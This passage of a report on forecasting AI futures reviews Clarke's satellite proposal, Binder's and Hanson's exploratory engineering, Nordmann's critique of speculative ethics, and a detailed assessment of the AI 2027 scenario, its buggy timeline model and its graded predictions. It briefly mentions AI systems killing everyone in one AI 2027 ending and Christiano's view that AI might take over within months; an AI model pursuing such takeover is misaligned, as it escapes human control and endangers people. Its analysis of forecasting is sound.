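*Extra-Terrestrial Relays*, which Arthur C. Clarke published in a radio magazine in 1945, proposed using space stations to relay radio and television around the world. Its argument was much more careful than his looser predictions, a little under half of which came true. A satellite just outside the atmosphere, about 6,650 km from the Earth's centre, takes 90 minutes to complete an orbit. Orbital time is proportional to the distance from the centre raised to the power 3/2. A day is 16 times as long as 90 minutes, so a satellite with a one-day orbit must be 16<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 6.3, times as far from the centre, at roughly 42,000 km. Above the equator, it would stay over the same spot on the ground, and three such stations could cover the globe.

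Clarke then checked whether the idea was technically feasible. He estimated that one station could broadcast to everyone below it with 1.2 kilowatts, whereas London's television service at the time used about 3 kilowatts to reach less than 50 miles. Sunlight could supply the power. Using the rocket equation, he found that a single-stage rocket could not reach orbit but a multi-stage rocket could.

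Herman Potočnik had already described the orbit in 1929, and Clarke cited him, as History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts Communication by Geosynchronous Satellites* notes. Clarke's proposal was sound. He wrote in American Heritage that the first relay from orbit came in December 1958, when a satellite broadcast President Eisenhower's Christmas message. By 2021 more than 500 active satellites used the 24-hour orbit, according to Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke*.

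The article did worse on matters that physics alone couldn't settle. Clarke gave his stations living quarters and a crew, relieved by a regular rocket service. He thought atomic rockets were probably less than twenty years away. He also concluded that long-distance relay chains on the ground were hardly worth building, and that even local television networks might last only 20 to 30 years. Those networks lasted far longer. Clarke's physics would have served a telephone company well, but following his business forecasts would have led it to stop laying cable, and seabed cables now carry most data between continents.

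### Adding assumptions about AI

People who expect AI to transform the world quickly often skip such calculations. Cotra has written that within a year or two of starting to invent technologies, superhuman AI agents will probably have developed "truly sci-fi technologies" such as spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), Denain and Ho accepted that automating AI research might quickly make AI far more capable, but pointed out that almost nobody had worked out how hard the technologies themselves would be to build. The essay appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter but gives only their own views.

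Denain and Ho propose starting with one concretely defined technology, such as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward. The researcher then states what the AI can do, how many copies of it are running, how fast they work and what equipment they control. Finally, the researcher estimates how long these AI systems would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would use, and checks how the answer changes with the assumptions.

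A hypothetical example shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose developing a new material takes 1,000 rounds of work, each with a week of thinking and a week in the laboratory. People would need about 38 years. AI that thinks 100 times faster would still need more than 19 years, because the experiments would take as long as before. If it could also run ten experiments at once, and they were as useful as ten run in sequence, it would need about two years. Laboratory space matters more than intelligence in this example, so a forecast of the AI's intelligence alone would leave out the more important factor.

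Denain and Ho answer three objections, one of which is that others have already done this work. They reply that most existing work forecasts GDP, which is a poor guide to whether a particular technology will exist. Other researchers point out that fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly but is weak evidence about factories. Exploratory engineers have come closer to doing this work. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for instance, worked through the physics of self-copying probes and argued that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. But such studies rarely include explicit assumptions about AI.

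Another objection is that exploratory engineering never works. Denain and Ho cite Tsiolkovsky and Clarke, but admit that they selected these examples and that the record might look much worse if all the failures were visible. Sokolsky, a historian of rocketry, counts about 30 designs for reaction-driven flying vehicles in the nineteenth century alone, and none of them took anyone to space. The idea's apparent simplicity attracted many inventors, so their designs may not be a fair comparison with Tsiolkovsky's calculation. A proper test would collect old proposals that included calculations, then count how many contained errors in the physics and how many led to something people built.

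Denain and Ho suggest modelling AI systems that are only as good as top human experts. This responds to the remaining objection, that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. If a billion expert-level systems could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. A finding that expert-level systems would fail leaves open whether smarter ones would, but people would then know which abilities to argue about.

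### Solar power that copies itself

Denain and Ho know of only one public example of what they propose, by Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how quickly an energy system could generate the energy needed to build a copy of itself if robots did all the work. He proposes solar panels made of thin plastic film that robots would unroll across the ground. The film would weigh about 100 grams per square metre and last one year instead of the usual 25, because panels that last decades are unnecessary in an economy that doubles every few months.

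With batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, each watt of average output takes about 0.90 megajoules to build. One watt supplies 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the system repays its energy in

0.90 / 0.0864 ≈ 10.4 days

If nothing else held it back, capacity could double in about a week. Counting the energy that goes into the factories raises this to 13 days, and counting delays in processing and construction raises it to 16. Binder's other designs, which have longer transport delays, give doubling times of between ten days and a month.

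This is less certain than the rocket equation, because it depends on estimates for dozens of materials and processes, some of which Binder made with the help of Claude. The battery design also needs a catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. But if every part took twice as much energy to make, the system would still generate that much energy in three weeks, compared with about a year for energy systems today. So the conclusion that energy alone need not hold growth to today's pace is fairly robust. It doesn't establish that the economy could double in weeks. Binder thinks robots and computer chips could limit growth more than energy does, since they need long supply chains.

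*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the whole economy could grow, using official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. If AI and robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, physical output could double about once a year with no new technology. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20 months. The first doubling would take several years, because today's economy has few robots and few machines for making them.

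Binder also addresses the weak links in economists' growth models. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, so production could grow twenty-fold before labour ran short. This argument holds for a task most people can learn, such as sorting parcels, but not if the remaining task is repairing chip-making machines and only a few thousand people know how.

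Binder's predictions about what governments will do are less well supported. He expects attempts to ban such growth to fail, because a country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer and "someone would say yes". He may be right, but the 2017 tables contain nothing about treaties or elections. Vasco Grilo, sharing the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) on a forum, wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about its likelihood. The same can fairly be said of exploratory engineering in general. Binder's analyses rebut arguments that such growth is physically impossible, but leave open whether it is politically likely.

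### From machines to a whole society

The economist Robin Hanson found the same weakness in Drexler, whose books describe factories that build products atom by atom. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that physical law allows such factories and that they would shorten supply chains and make goods cheap. But this is consistent with steady progress over centuries. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10–30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, which left one to three centuries to go. Drexler expected a sudden arrival and, in Hanson's view, gave no argument for it. Drexler also thought that people rich enough to have all they needed would stop competing, which few economists believe. A reader replied that Hanson's estimate assumed human minds would do the work, and that machine intelligence could make it much faster. Denain and Ho want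 researchers to work out this kind of difference.

Hanson thought technologists made such mistakes because they improvised their social science. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the fullest attempt to avoid them. He keeps one premise common in science fiction, that engineers can scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. He calls these brain emulations "ems", assumes they arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, and applies standard economics, physics and social science to ask how they would live.

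He concludes that wages would fall almost to the cost of running an em. Once one good em lawyer exists, anyone with the hardware can run another copy. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and earns $20, people will keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down to not much more than $1. Ordinary humans can't live on that, so they have to rely on investments, and those who own nothing depend on charity or the state.

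Hanson uses the speed of light to predict where ems, or emulated human minds, would live. An em on fast hardware might think a thousand times faster than a person. If people notice a delay of a tenth of a second in conversation, this em would notice a delay of a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 km in that time, so the em's colleagues would have to be within 15 km to reply without a noticeable delay. Hanson therefore expects most ems to crowd into a few dense cities, packed with computers and cooling equipment.

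Hanson's account of institutions relies less on physics. Employers would copy the most productive people, so he expects most ems to descend from perhaps a few hundred humans. Copies of the same person would trust one another, and these "clans" would take over some of the work that families, firms and banks do now. Many ems would be copies made for one task and ended when it was done. He also expects ems to return to values more like those of traditional farmers, because they would be poor. The economy might double every month or so, and the era might last only a year or two.

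Reviewers objected that confidence has to fall as one derivation is built on another, as the conjunction rule implies. This objection weakens some of Hanson's conclusions much more than others. His conclusion that farmers' values will return holds only if his argument about wages is also right, but a reader can reject both and still accept his argument about cities.

They also doubted that social science would transfer to ems. Economists and psychologists have studied people who cannot be copied. Nobody has data on how an employee behaves when he knows he will cease to exist this afternoon while a thousand copies of him carry on. Hanson can reply that ems are human minds by assumption, so human psychology is the best available guide. That reply is reasonable for how an em feels about boredom or friendship, but much weaker for loyalty between copies.

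Hanson's premise has not come true so far, since the AI systems of 2026 are not copies of anyone's brain. Some of his arguments still apply without it. His argument about wages assumes only that workers are cheap to copy, so it applies to any AI that can fully replace a person. But there is little reason to expect his argument about clans to hold for a language model, because it depends on human feelings of kinship.

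### When "if" turns into "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that working out the effects of unbuilt technology misled people, however careful the derivations. In *If and Then* (2007), he wrote about the ethics of nanotechnology, where scholars were debating immortality and thought-reading machines. He noticed that their sentences began with a remote possibility and ended with something that demanded action now. For example, if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure was like murder. In the debate, this became the claim that anyone who questions research on ageing today is complicit in murder, although nobody had shown that the research could succeed.

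In the report's terms, a projection had become a forecast without anyone estimating the probability of its premise. If there is a 10% chance that brain emulation will exist by 2100, and an 80% chance that wages would collapse if it did, the chance of a collapse by this route is 8%. Someone who has spent a month studying wages under brain emulation may mistake the 80% for the overall chance of a collapse.

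Nordmann also distinguished what the laws of nature permit from what people can build, and accused enthusiasts of treating the two as the same. He contrasted these enthusiasts with people worried about global warming, who first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He argued that ethical attention is scarce and that concern about the distant future was diverting it from present problems, such as brain implants that already altered patients' moods. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly complains that the promise of AGI "just over the horizon" is skewing debates about AI's current effects on society.

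Nordmann's reasoning now looks stronger than his judgement of which futures were too remote. In 2006, Nick Bostrom wrote that anyone picturing 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann called the prospect "incredible" and replied that being unable to rule something out is no reason to take it seriously. He was right that uncertainty alone doesn't make something likely. But by 2026 the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AGI, strictly defined, in 2050, and a government that had followed Nordmann's advice would have had nineteen fewer years to think about it.

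The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that keeping speculative scenarios out of ethics would leave scientific progress without guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical work. She considered it a distraction to ask whether an issue is current or likely, and thought people should concentrate on whatever would do the most good. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends preparing for an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. For example, it justifies spending up to $1 billion to remove a 1% chance of losing $100 billion.

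Roache's reply refutes the case for banning speculation, but it doesn't justify the slip from "if" to "then", because her calculation depends on the 1% probability that people leave out when they make that slip. Nordmann saw nothing wrong with imagining enhanced humans as a thought experiment, as long as nobody mistook it for foresight. Grunwald, who studies how societies assess new technologies, later took a middle position, arguing that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology if the people speculating make clear what kind of knowledge it is.

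Even a rough probability for the premise changes what a planner should do. A government that gives brain emulation a 1% chance this century might sensibly pay a few economists to study the wages of emulated workers, but it would be foolish to redesign its pension system around emulation.

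## AI 2027 and other scenarios offered as forecasts

Exploratory engineers can show that robots could build power plants very quickly, but not when anyone will start or how governments will respond. Scenario writers take on those questions by putting events in order and dating them. Most of them write several scenarios and decline to say which is likely. In April 2025 a team of five instead published AI 2027, which follows one main path. They called it their best guess and invited people to check it against events.

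### How the team wrote AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which stands in for the leading AI developer. In 2025 the first AI agents impress people in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming job its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. AI then takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within the year. The story has two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and AI kills everyone, and another in which people slow down and survive.

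Five people wrote *AI 2027*, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who tops the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

The AI 2027 team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each following period until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the disastrous ending first and later added a hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. They also drew on comments from more than 100 readers and about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style. Research supplements cover the arrival of superhuman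 coders, the speed of progress after that, computing power, the goals AI systems might have, and security.

Writing forward in this way makes contradictions easier to notice, because each period has to follow from the one before. But the writers also come to know a single path very well, and the experiments on imagined events suggest that this will make it seem more likely than it is. War games help somewhat, because players do things that no author would have chosen for them, but 25 games run by one team are not a representative sample of possible futures.

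The AI 2027 team called their task "impossible" and compared it to predicting how a third world war would unfold, which armies also try to do.

### Why the year in the title was not the median

The title gives the authors' *modal* year, the single year they thought most likely. Their *median*, the date with a 50% chance of arrival before it, was later. The two differ when a distribution is skewed, as forecasts of AGI usually are, because AGI can't arrive before today but could take many decades. Here is an invented example from the point of view of someone in early 2026:

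| Year | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031–2035 | 17% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | – |

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but gives a median of 2029 and a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

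Real forecasts can be much more lopsided. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His 10% and 50% dates are less than three years apart, while his 50% and 90% dates are almost 41 years apart.

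Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the AI 2027 team began writing. Modelling during the project, along with other evidence, moved it to 2028. The team considered shifting the story by a year but decided this would take a lot of work and change none of the implications. When they published, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

The AI 2027 team mentioned the difference between its most likely year and its median in a footnote, and many readers missed it. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, the team's organisation, complains that the *Guardian* and other newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The complaint is fair, but people will naturally take a year in a title as the prediction.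 The team added a plain explanation to the front page only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

### A curve that reaches infinity

To show why 2027 was plausible, the team published a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. Its simpler version extrapolates METR's time horizons, measured at an 80% success rate, to the length of task a superhuman coder would need to handle. The team gave 45% weight to a constant doubling time, 10% to a slowing trend, and 45% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

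In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of this model, aimed mainly at the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes time t, and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

t + td + td<sup>2</sup> + … + td<sup>n−1</sup> = t × (1 − d<sup>n</sup>) / (1 − d)

When d is less than 1, d<sup>n</sup> shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time never exceeds t / (1 − d). The model used 4.5 months for t and 0.9 for d, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months.

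The table shows what this means for a time horizon that starts at 15 minutes. It leaves out any speed-up from AI doing AI research, which the model adds separately.

| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 5 working years |
| 44 | 220 hours | about 9 million working years |
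| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The two curves are hard to tell apart for the first year but differ greatly by the third. The 45 months do not depend on how capable AI is at the start, which bothered titotal most. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and found that the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the team argues that how fast the horizon doubles should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Under this rule, a starting horizon of one millisecond would take about three years to double, and the curve would reach infinity after about 30 years instead of four.

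That is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't make the date any more certain, because the date still depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 5% less time, the limit moves from 45 months to ten years. Yet the original model fixed this reduction at exactly 10% in every superexponential run.

Lifland later tried to estimate d by judging how much harder some tasks are than others, without looking at what the answers implied for the model. Comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks gave 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the limits are 64 and 15 months, respectively. He did not consider this strong evidence, and chose 0.92 for the next model.

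### Whether the trend should bend upwards at all

The team's main argument for a superexponential curve starts by supposing that an AI eventually does every programming task better than people, however long the task takes them. No task would be too long for such an AI, so its time horizon would be infinite. A quantity that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if such an AI ever exists, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. METR's researchers made the same argument when they introduced the measure.

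titotal doubted that an infinite horizon means anything, since a person given unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount. But the horizon is measured against people, so an infinite horizon requires only that AI keep up with them at every length. The argument has a different weakness for forecasters. It shows that growth must speed up at some time before such an AI arrives, but not that it has already begun to, or by how much. Lifland's own guess was that the effect would become substantial somewhere between week-long and month-long tasks.

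The team also argue that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. In their view, going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks takes planning, dividing up work and catching mistakes, which are skills that apply to almost any long project. titotal suspected the opposite for language models, because an amateur can finish a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job takes experience, and the training data contain far fewer examples of such work. Neither side had measurements of tasks that long.

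Past data could not settle the matter either. titotal fitted two different curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted almost perfectly, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The team liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

By August 2026 they had come some way towards titotal's view of the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead listed the dispute over superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, along with the problem that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. They now prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the wait is

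doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19), or 21 months, for a date of May 2028.

This formula can't shoot to infinity, but its inputs are also in dispute. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought the true figure was higher because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4, but people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, while starting from 4, with the 3.5-month doubling time the team derived from Anthropic's surveys, moves it to May 2027.

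### Bugs and repairs

titotal also found outright mistakes. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.1 and would speed it up by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the mean only to the part above 1, which gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards. Before 2025 the speed-up fell below 1, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down compared with having no AI at all. Fixing this bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months.

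The website also had a graph with a curve rising steeply through METR's data, but the curve did not come from the model. It was a rough sketch in which each doubling was meant to get 15% easier, and a bug made it differ even from that. Alexander and Kokotajlo had cited new results that landed near the curve as weak evidence for their forecast. The team apologised and added that the sketch was higher in 2025 than the model's central path, so comparing new results with the real model would have made their case look better.

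Together, the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted moved the simpler model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The team, which paid each critic $500, describes corrections of this size as normal in a young field. That is probably true, and it is a reason to put little weight on any date from such a model until outsiders have checked the code.

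### What the story owed to the model

titotal's broader charge was that a gripping story and research that looked rigorous had lent each other credibility. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and few of them can have read the code. Someone who saw the graphs might reasonably have assumed that the team had calculated the date and then written the story around it.

They had not. In a forum discussion, Kokotajlo and Lifland reconstructed what had happened from memory. They had worked on the story and the supplements side by side for months. The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's own median, which rested on general arguments and a crude early version of the model. The later timeline model served mostly as a check, and they would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. Lifland estimated that the timeline model took about 5% as much effort as the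 scenario, and thought almost none of the scenario's reviewers had looked at it. Other parts had more influence on the story. The team copied the forecasts of computing power straight into it, and the early work on AI goals determined those of the fictional AI systems.

This defence works against the accusation that a bug produced the story, because the repaired model still gave a probability of about 30% by the end of 2027. The date passed the check, but the check was not very independent, since people who already believed in 2027 chose the inputs. And if the model was only a minor sanity check, it can't also be a major reason to believe the story. Readers who found the date convincing because of the graphs therefore have less reason to rely on it than they thought.

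The two sides also disagreed about what to do with weak models. titotal thought people should not base life decisions on a model that lacks both strong theory and a good track record, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid making assumptions about when AGI will arrive. Law school, for example, has a high upfront cost and a benefit spread over a career. Someone deciding whether to go is in effect assuming that AGI is far away if she ignores it, or that it may be near if she avoids all such commitments. *The practical value of flawed models*, by a forecaster who had set the chance of superexponential growth to roughly zero in a personal copy of the code, likewise accepts titotal's technical points but not the conclusion about decisions.

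Lifland is right that the student needs some probability, but she can get one without this model. If she would go to law school whether the chance of AGI before she graduates is 10% or 30%, the dispute over the curve doesn't affect her decision.

### Grading the first year

*AI 2027* can be checked because it gives numbers for specific dates. Most of those numbers came without probabilities, so they can't be given a Brier score. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) instead measures how fast events happened compared with the scenario. If something takes ten months in the scenario and twenty in reality, the pace is 50%.

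They found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the story. Later data raised their estimate to about 75% by July, and in August they estimated 70–90%.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
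| Growth of 80% time horizons | The model's central path | 104% of that pace |
| Growth of 80% time horizons | The curve on the website | 66% of that pace |

The last two rows describe the same AI systems, which were on schedule relative to the model but a third too slow relative to the faulty graph.

The method of averaging matters almost as much. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories before combining them, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. This mean is different from July's figure, which came from new data. The two methods differ when categories hold unequal numbers of predictions. For example, if one category holds six predictions at 90% and two others hold one each at 30%, the average over categories is 50% and the average over predictions is 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging by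 category, which made their record look worse.

At 65% of the story's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. In February the team expected the step to come later than that, because growth in computing power and research staff would probably slow.

Capabilities mostly advanced more slowly than the scenario predicted. The lowest grade, 17% of the predicted pace, went to how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the second half of the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025, so their forecast was too high throughout, although the rate of increase was about right. The 17% also rests on an educated guess, since nobody can observe the speed-up directly.

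The revenue forecast was AI 2027's clearest success. Actual revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario in the February grading and moved further ahead afterwards, while most other forecasters had underestimated it by about half. Revenue is better evidence of practical value than a benchmark score, because customers don't usually pay billions for something useless, but it is weak evidence of what happens to workers.

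Predictions about society are the hardest to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the descriptive passages to be on schedule, and some clearly were. For example, companies in the story advertise agents as personal assistants, though few people use them, and in July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip. But they also gave credit for the "spirit" of a passage in which programmers instruct agents through office chat programs, a practice that had not become especially common. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade a claim such as "the model was aligned" until something goes seriously wrong.

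The AI 2027 team was grading its own predictions, so an outside check is useful. A person in Hamburg who works on AI adoption and has no connection to the team has tracked 53 predictions from the scenario for about a year. By spring 2026, the tracker listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. That puts 27 of the 53, or 51%, on schedule or better. The share rises to 87% if the emerging and untestable predictions are left out, so a critic could accurately cite the first figure and a supporter the second.

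The tracker's owner noticed that dangers were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. In the story, an AI becomes a formidable hacker in early 2027. About a year before that date, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. Dealings between AI companies and the US Department of Defense were also ahead of the story's timeline. The owner admires *AI 2027* and chose which claims to follow, so the tracker is less independent than an audit would be.

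None of these grades tests the claim that made AI 2027 famous, that superintelligence follows within a year of automated coding. Until early 2027, the scenario describes fast but recognisable progress, which people who expect AI to be a normal technology could mostly accept. Full marks for 2025 would therefore show that its authors understand the AI industry well, but would be weaker evidence that they are right about superintelligence.

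### The forecast of November 2026

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029. He moved it to mid-2028 in April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 in August. METR then published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which would put reality five months *ahead* of the scenario. On November 10 all of them forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They define this milestone as the point when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Until then even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given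 it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The measurement was unlikely under their own model. Less than three months earlier, the model's most aggressive version had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. That should lower anyone's trust in the model. Suppose a reader was 80% sure that the model was sound, and thought there was a 20% chance of such a speed-up if it was unsound. Once she accepts METR's figure, she should be only about 44% sure that the model is sound.

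Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. Meanwhile, they kept using the model but discarded every simulation run that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining runs give a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. These are the most extreme few per cent of the original runs, so whatever made them extreme by November also drives their later results. Simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on that selection, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They are the better guide, though some use Anthropic's own reports about its staff.

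The forecast also depends heavily on one very rough estimate. METR's range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration on a logarithmic scale, an assumption that reproduces the team's figure of 1.7, then AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times. A value near the bottom of that range would remove much of the reason for the new dates.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other people's reactions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Many others remained sceptical. Those who changed their views were mostly responding to the same METR report, so their new views do not independently confirm it.

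The new dates apply only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the same article. If companies pause, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right. Otherwise, people can check it within about a year, which is true of few dramatic forecasts about AI.

### The scenario from 2021

The team's reputation rests partly on an earlier story. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described each of the next five years. His median estimate for the arrival of AGI was then about 2029. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story correctly predicted the rise of chain-of-thought (models reasoning in writing before they answer), the use of more computing power when models answer and not only during training, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing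 $100 million.

These predictions were specific and far from obvious in 2021. The team also say that the story got many things wrong, but they don't count them. For example, the story made propaganda a central effect of AI, and Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that it has been less effective than he feared. The science fiction writers likewise did better at predicting technology than its effects, although the story did correctly predict export controls, a political development.

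The 2021 story got several unusual things right together, so it deserves more weight than a lucky guess, though less than its reputation suggests, because people went back to it after it had done well. Nobody has collected the other AI scenarios from 2021 and graded them by the same rules, so there is no way to tell how unusual Kokotajlo's result was.

### Scenarios without a favourite

The first scenario planners were not trying to predict a single future. Herman Kahn, who later compiled the hundred forecasts for the year 2000, worked at RAND in the 1950s on how a nuclear war might start. Generals could plan for an all-out surprise attack without much imagination. Kahn wanted them to think through a crisis step by step, from a local dispute to an ultimatum to a first strike, and to ask at each step what either government could do to stop it. Such a scenario is useful if it reveals a decision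 that someone had overlooked, and it is not proved wrong if a general then prevents the war.

Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell around 1970. Shell's managers expected oil to stay cheap and plentiful, and they could easily have ignored a warning that it might not. So Wack's team also wrote out what would have to happen for the managers to be right. Companies would have to find enormous new oilfields, exporting countries would have to pump as much as their customers wanted even if they had no use for the money, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. The managers' expectation depended on all of these very unlikely conditions holding at once. When Arab producers cut exports in October 1973 and prices soared, Shell's managers had already thought about such a crisis.

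This story is one success from a company that went on writing scenarios for decades, though people often cite it as proof that scenarios work. Shell did not need to know the date of the embargo to benefit. Wack was trying to change what managers considered possible, which is a reasonable aim but makes scenario planning hard to evaluate, because nobody knows what the same managers would have done without the scenarios.

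The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, took this approach to advanced AI and wrote five scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its researchers started by listing 25 factors that could shape the path of AI, and cited as models for this step Shell's energy scenarios and those used by climate scientists. They kept revising the drafts as AI changed. Even if each factor could take only two values, there would be more than 33 million combinations, so five scenarios can illustrate very different futures but can't cover all the possibilities.

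The AI 2027 team also held a contest for alternatives to their own scenario. One entrant, titotal, submitted "Slopworld" and said explicitly that it was not a forecast. That caution is honest, but it means events can't count against titotal's story in the way they can against Kokotajlo's.

A set of scenarios with none singled out as most likely helps keep a planner from relying on one story, and she can look for plans that do tolerably well in all of them. A college might find that teaching statistics is worthwhile in every scenario. But borrowing heavily for a new law school might work well in four scenarios and fail badly in the fifth. The college should probably build if the fifth has a 2% chance of happening and probably shouldn't if it has a 40% chance, so it has to estimate that probability even if the scenario writers refused to.

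## Standards for a rigorous projection

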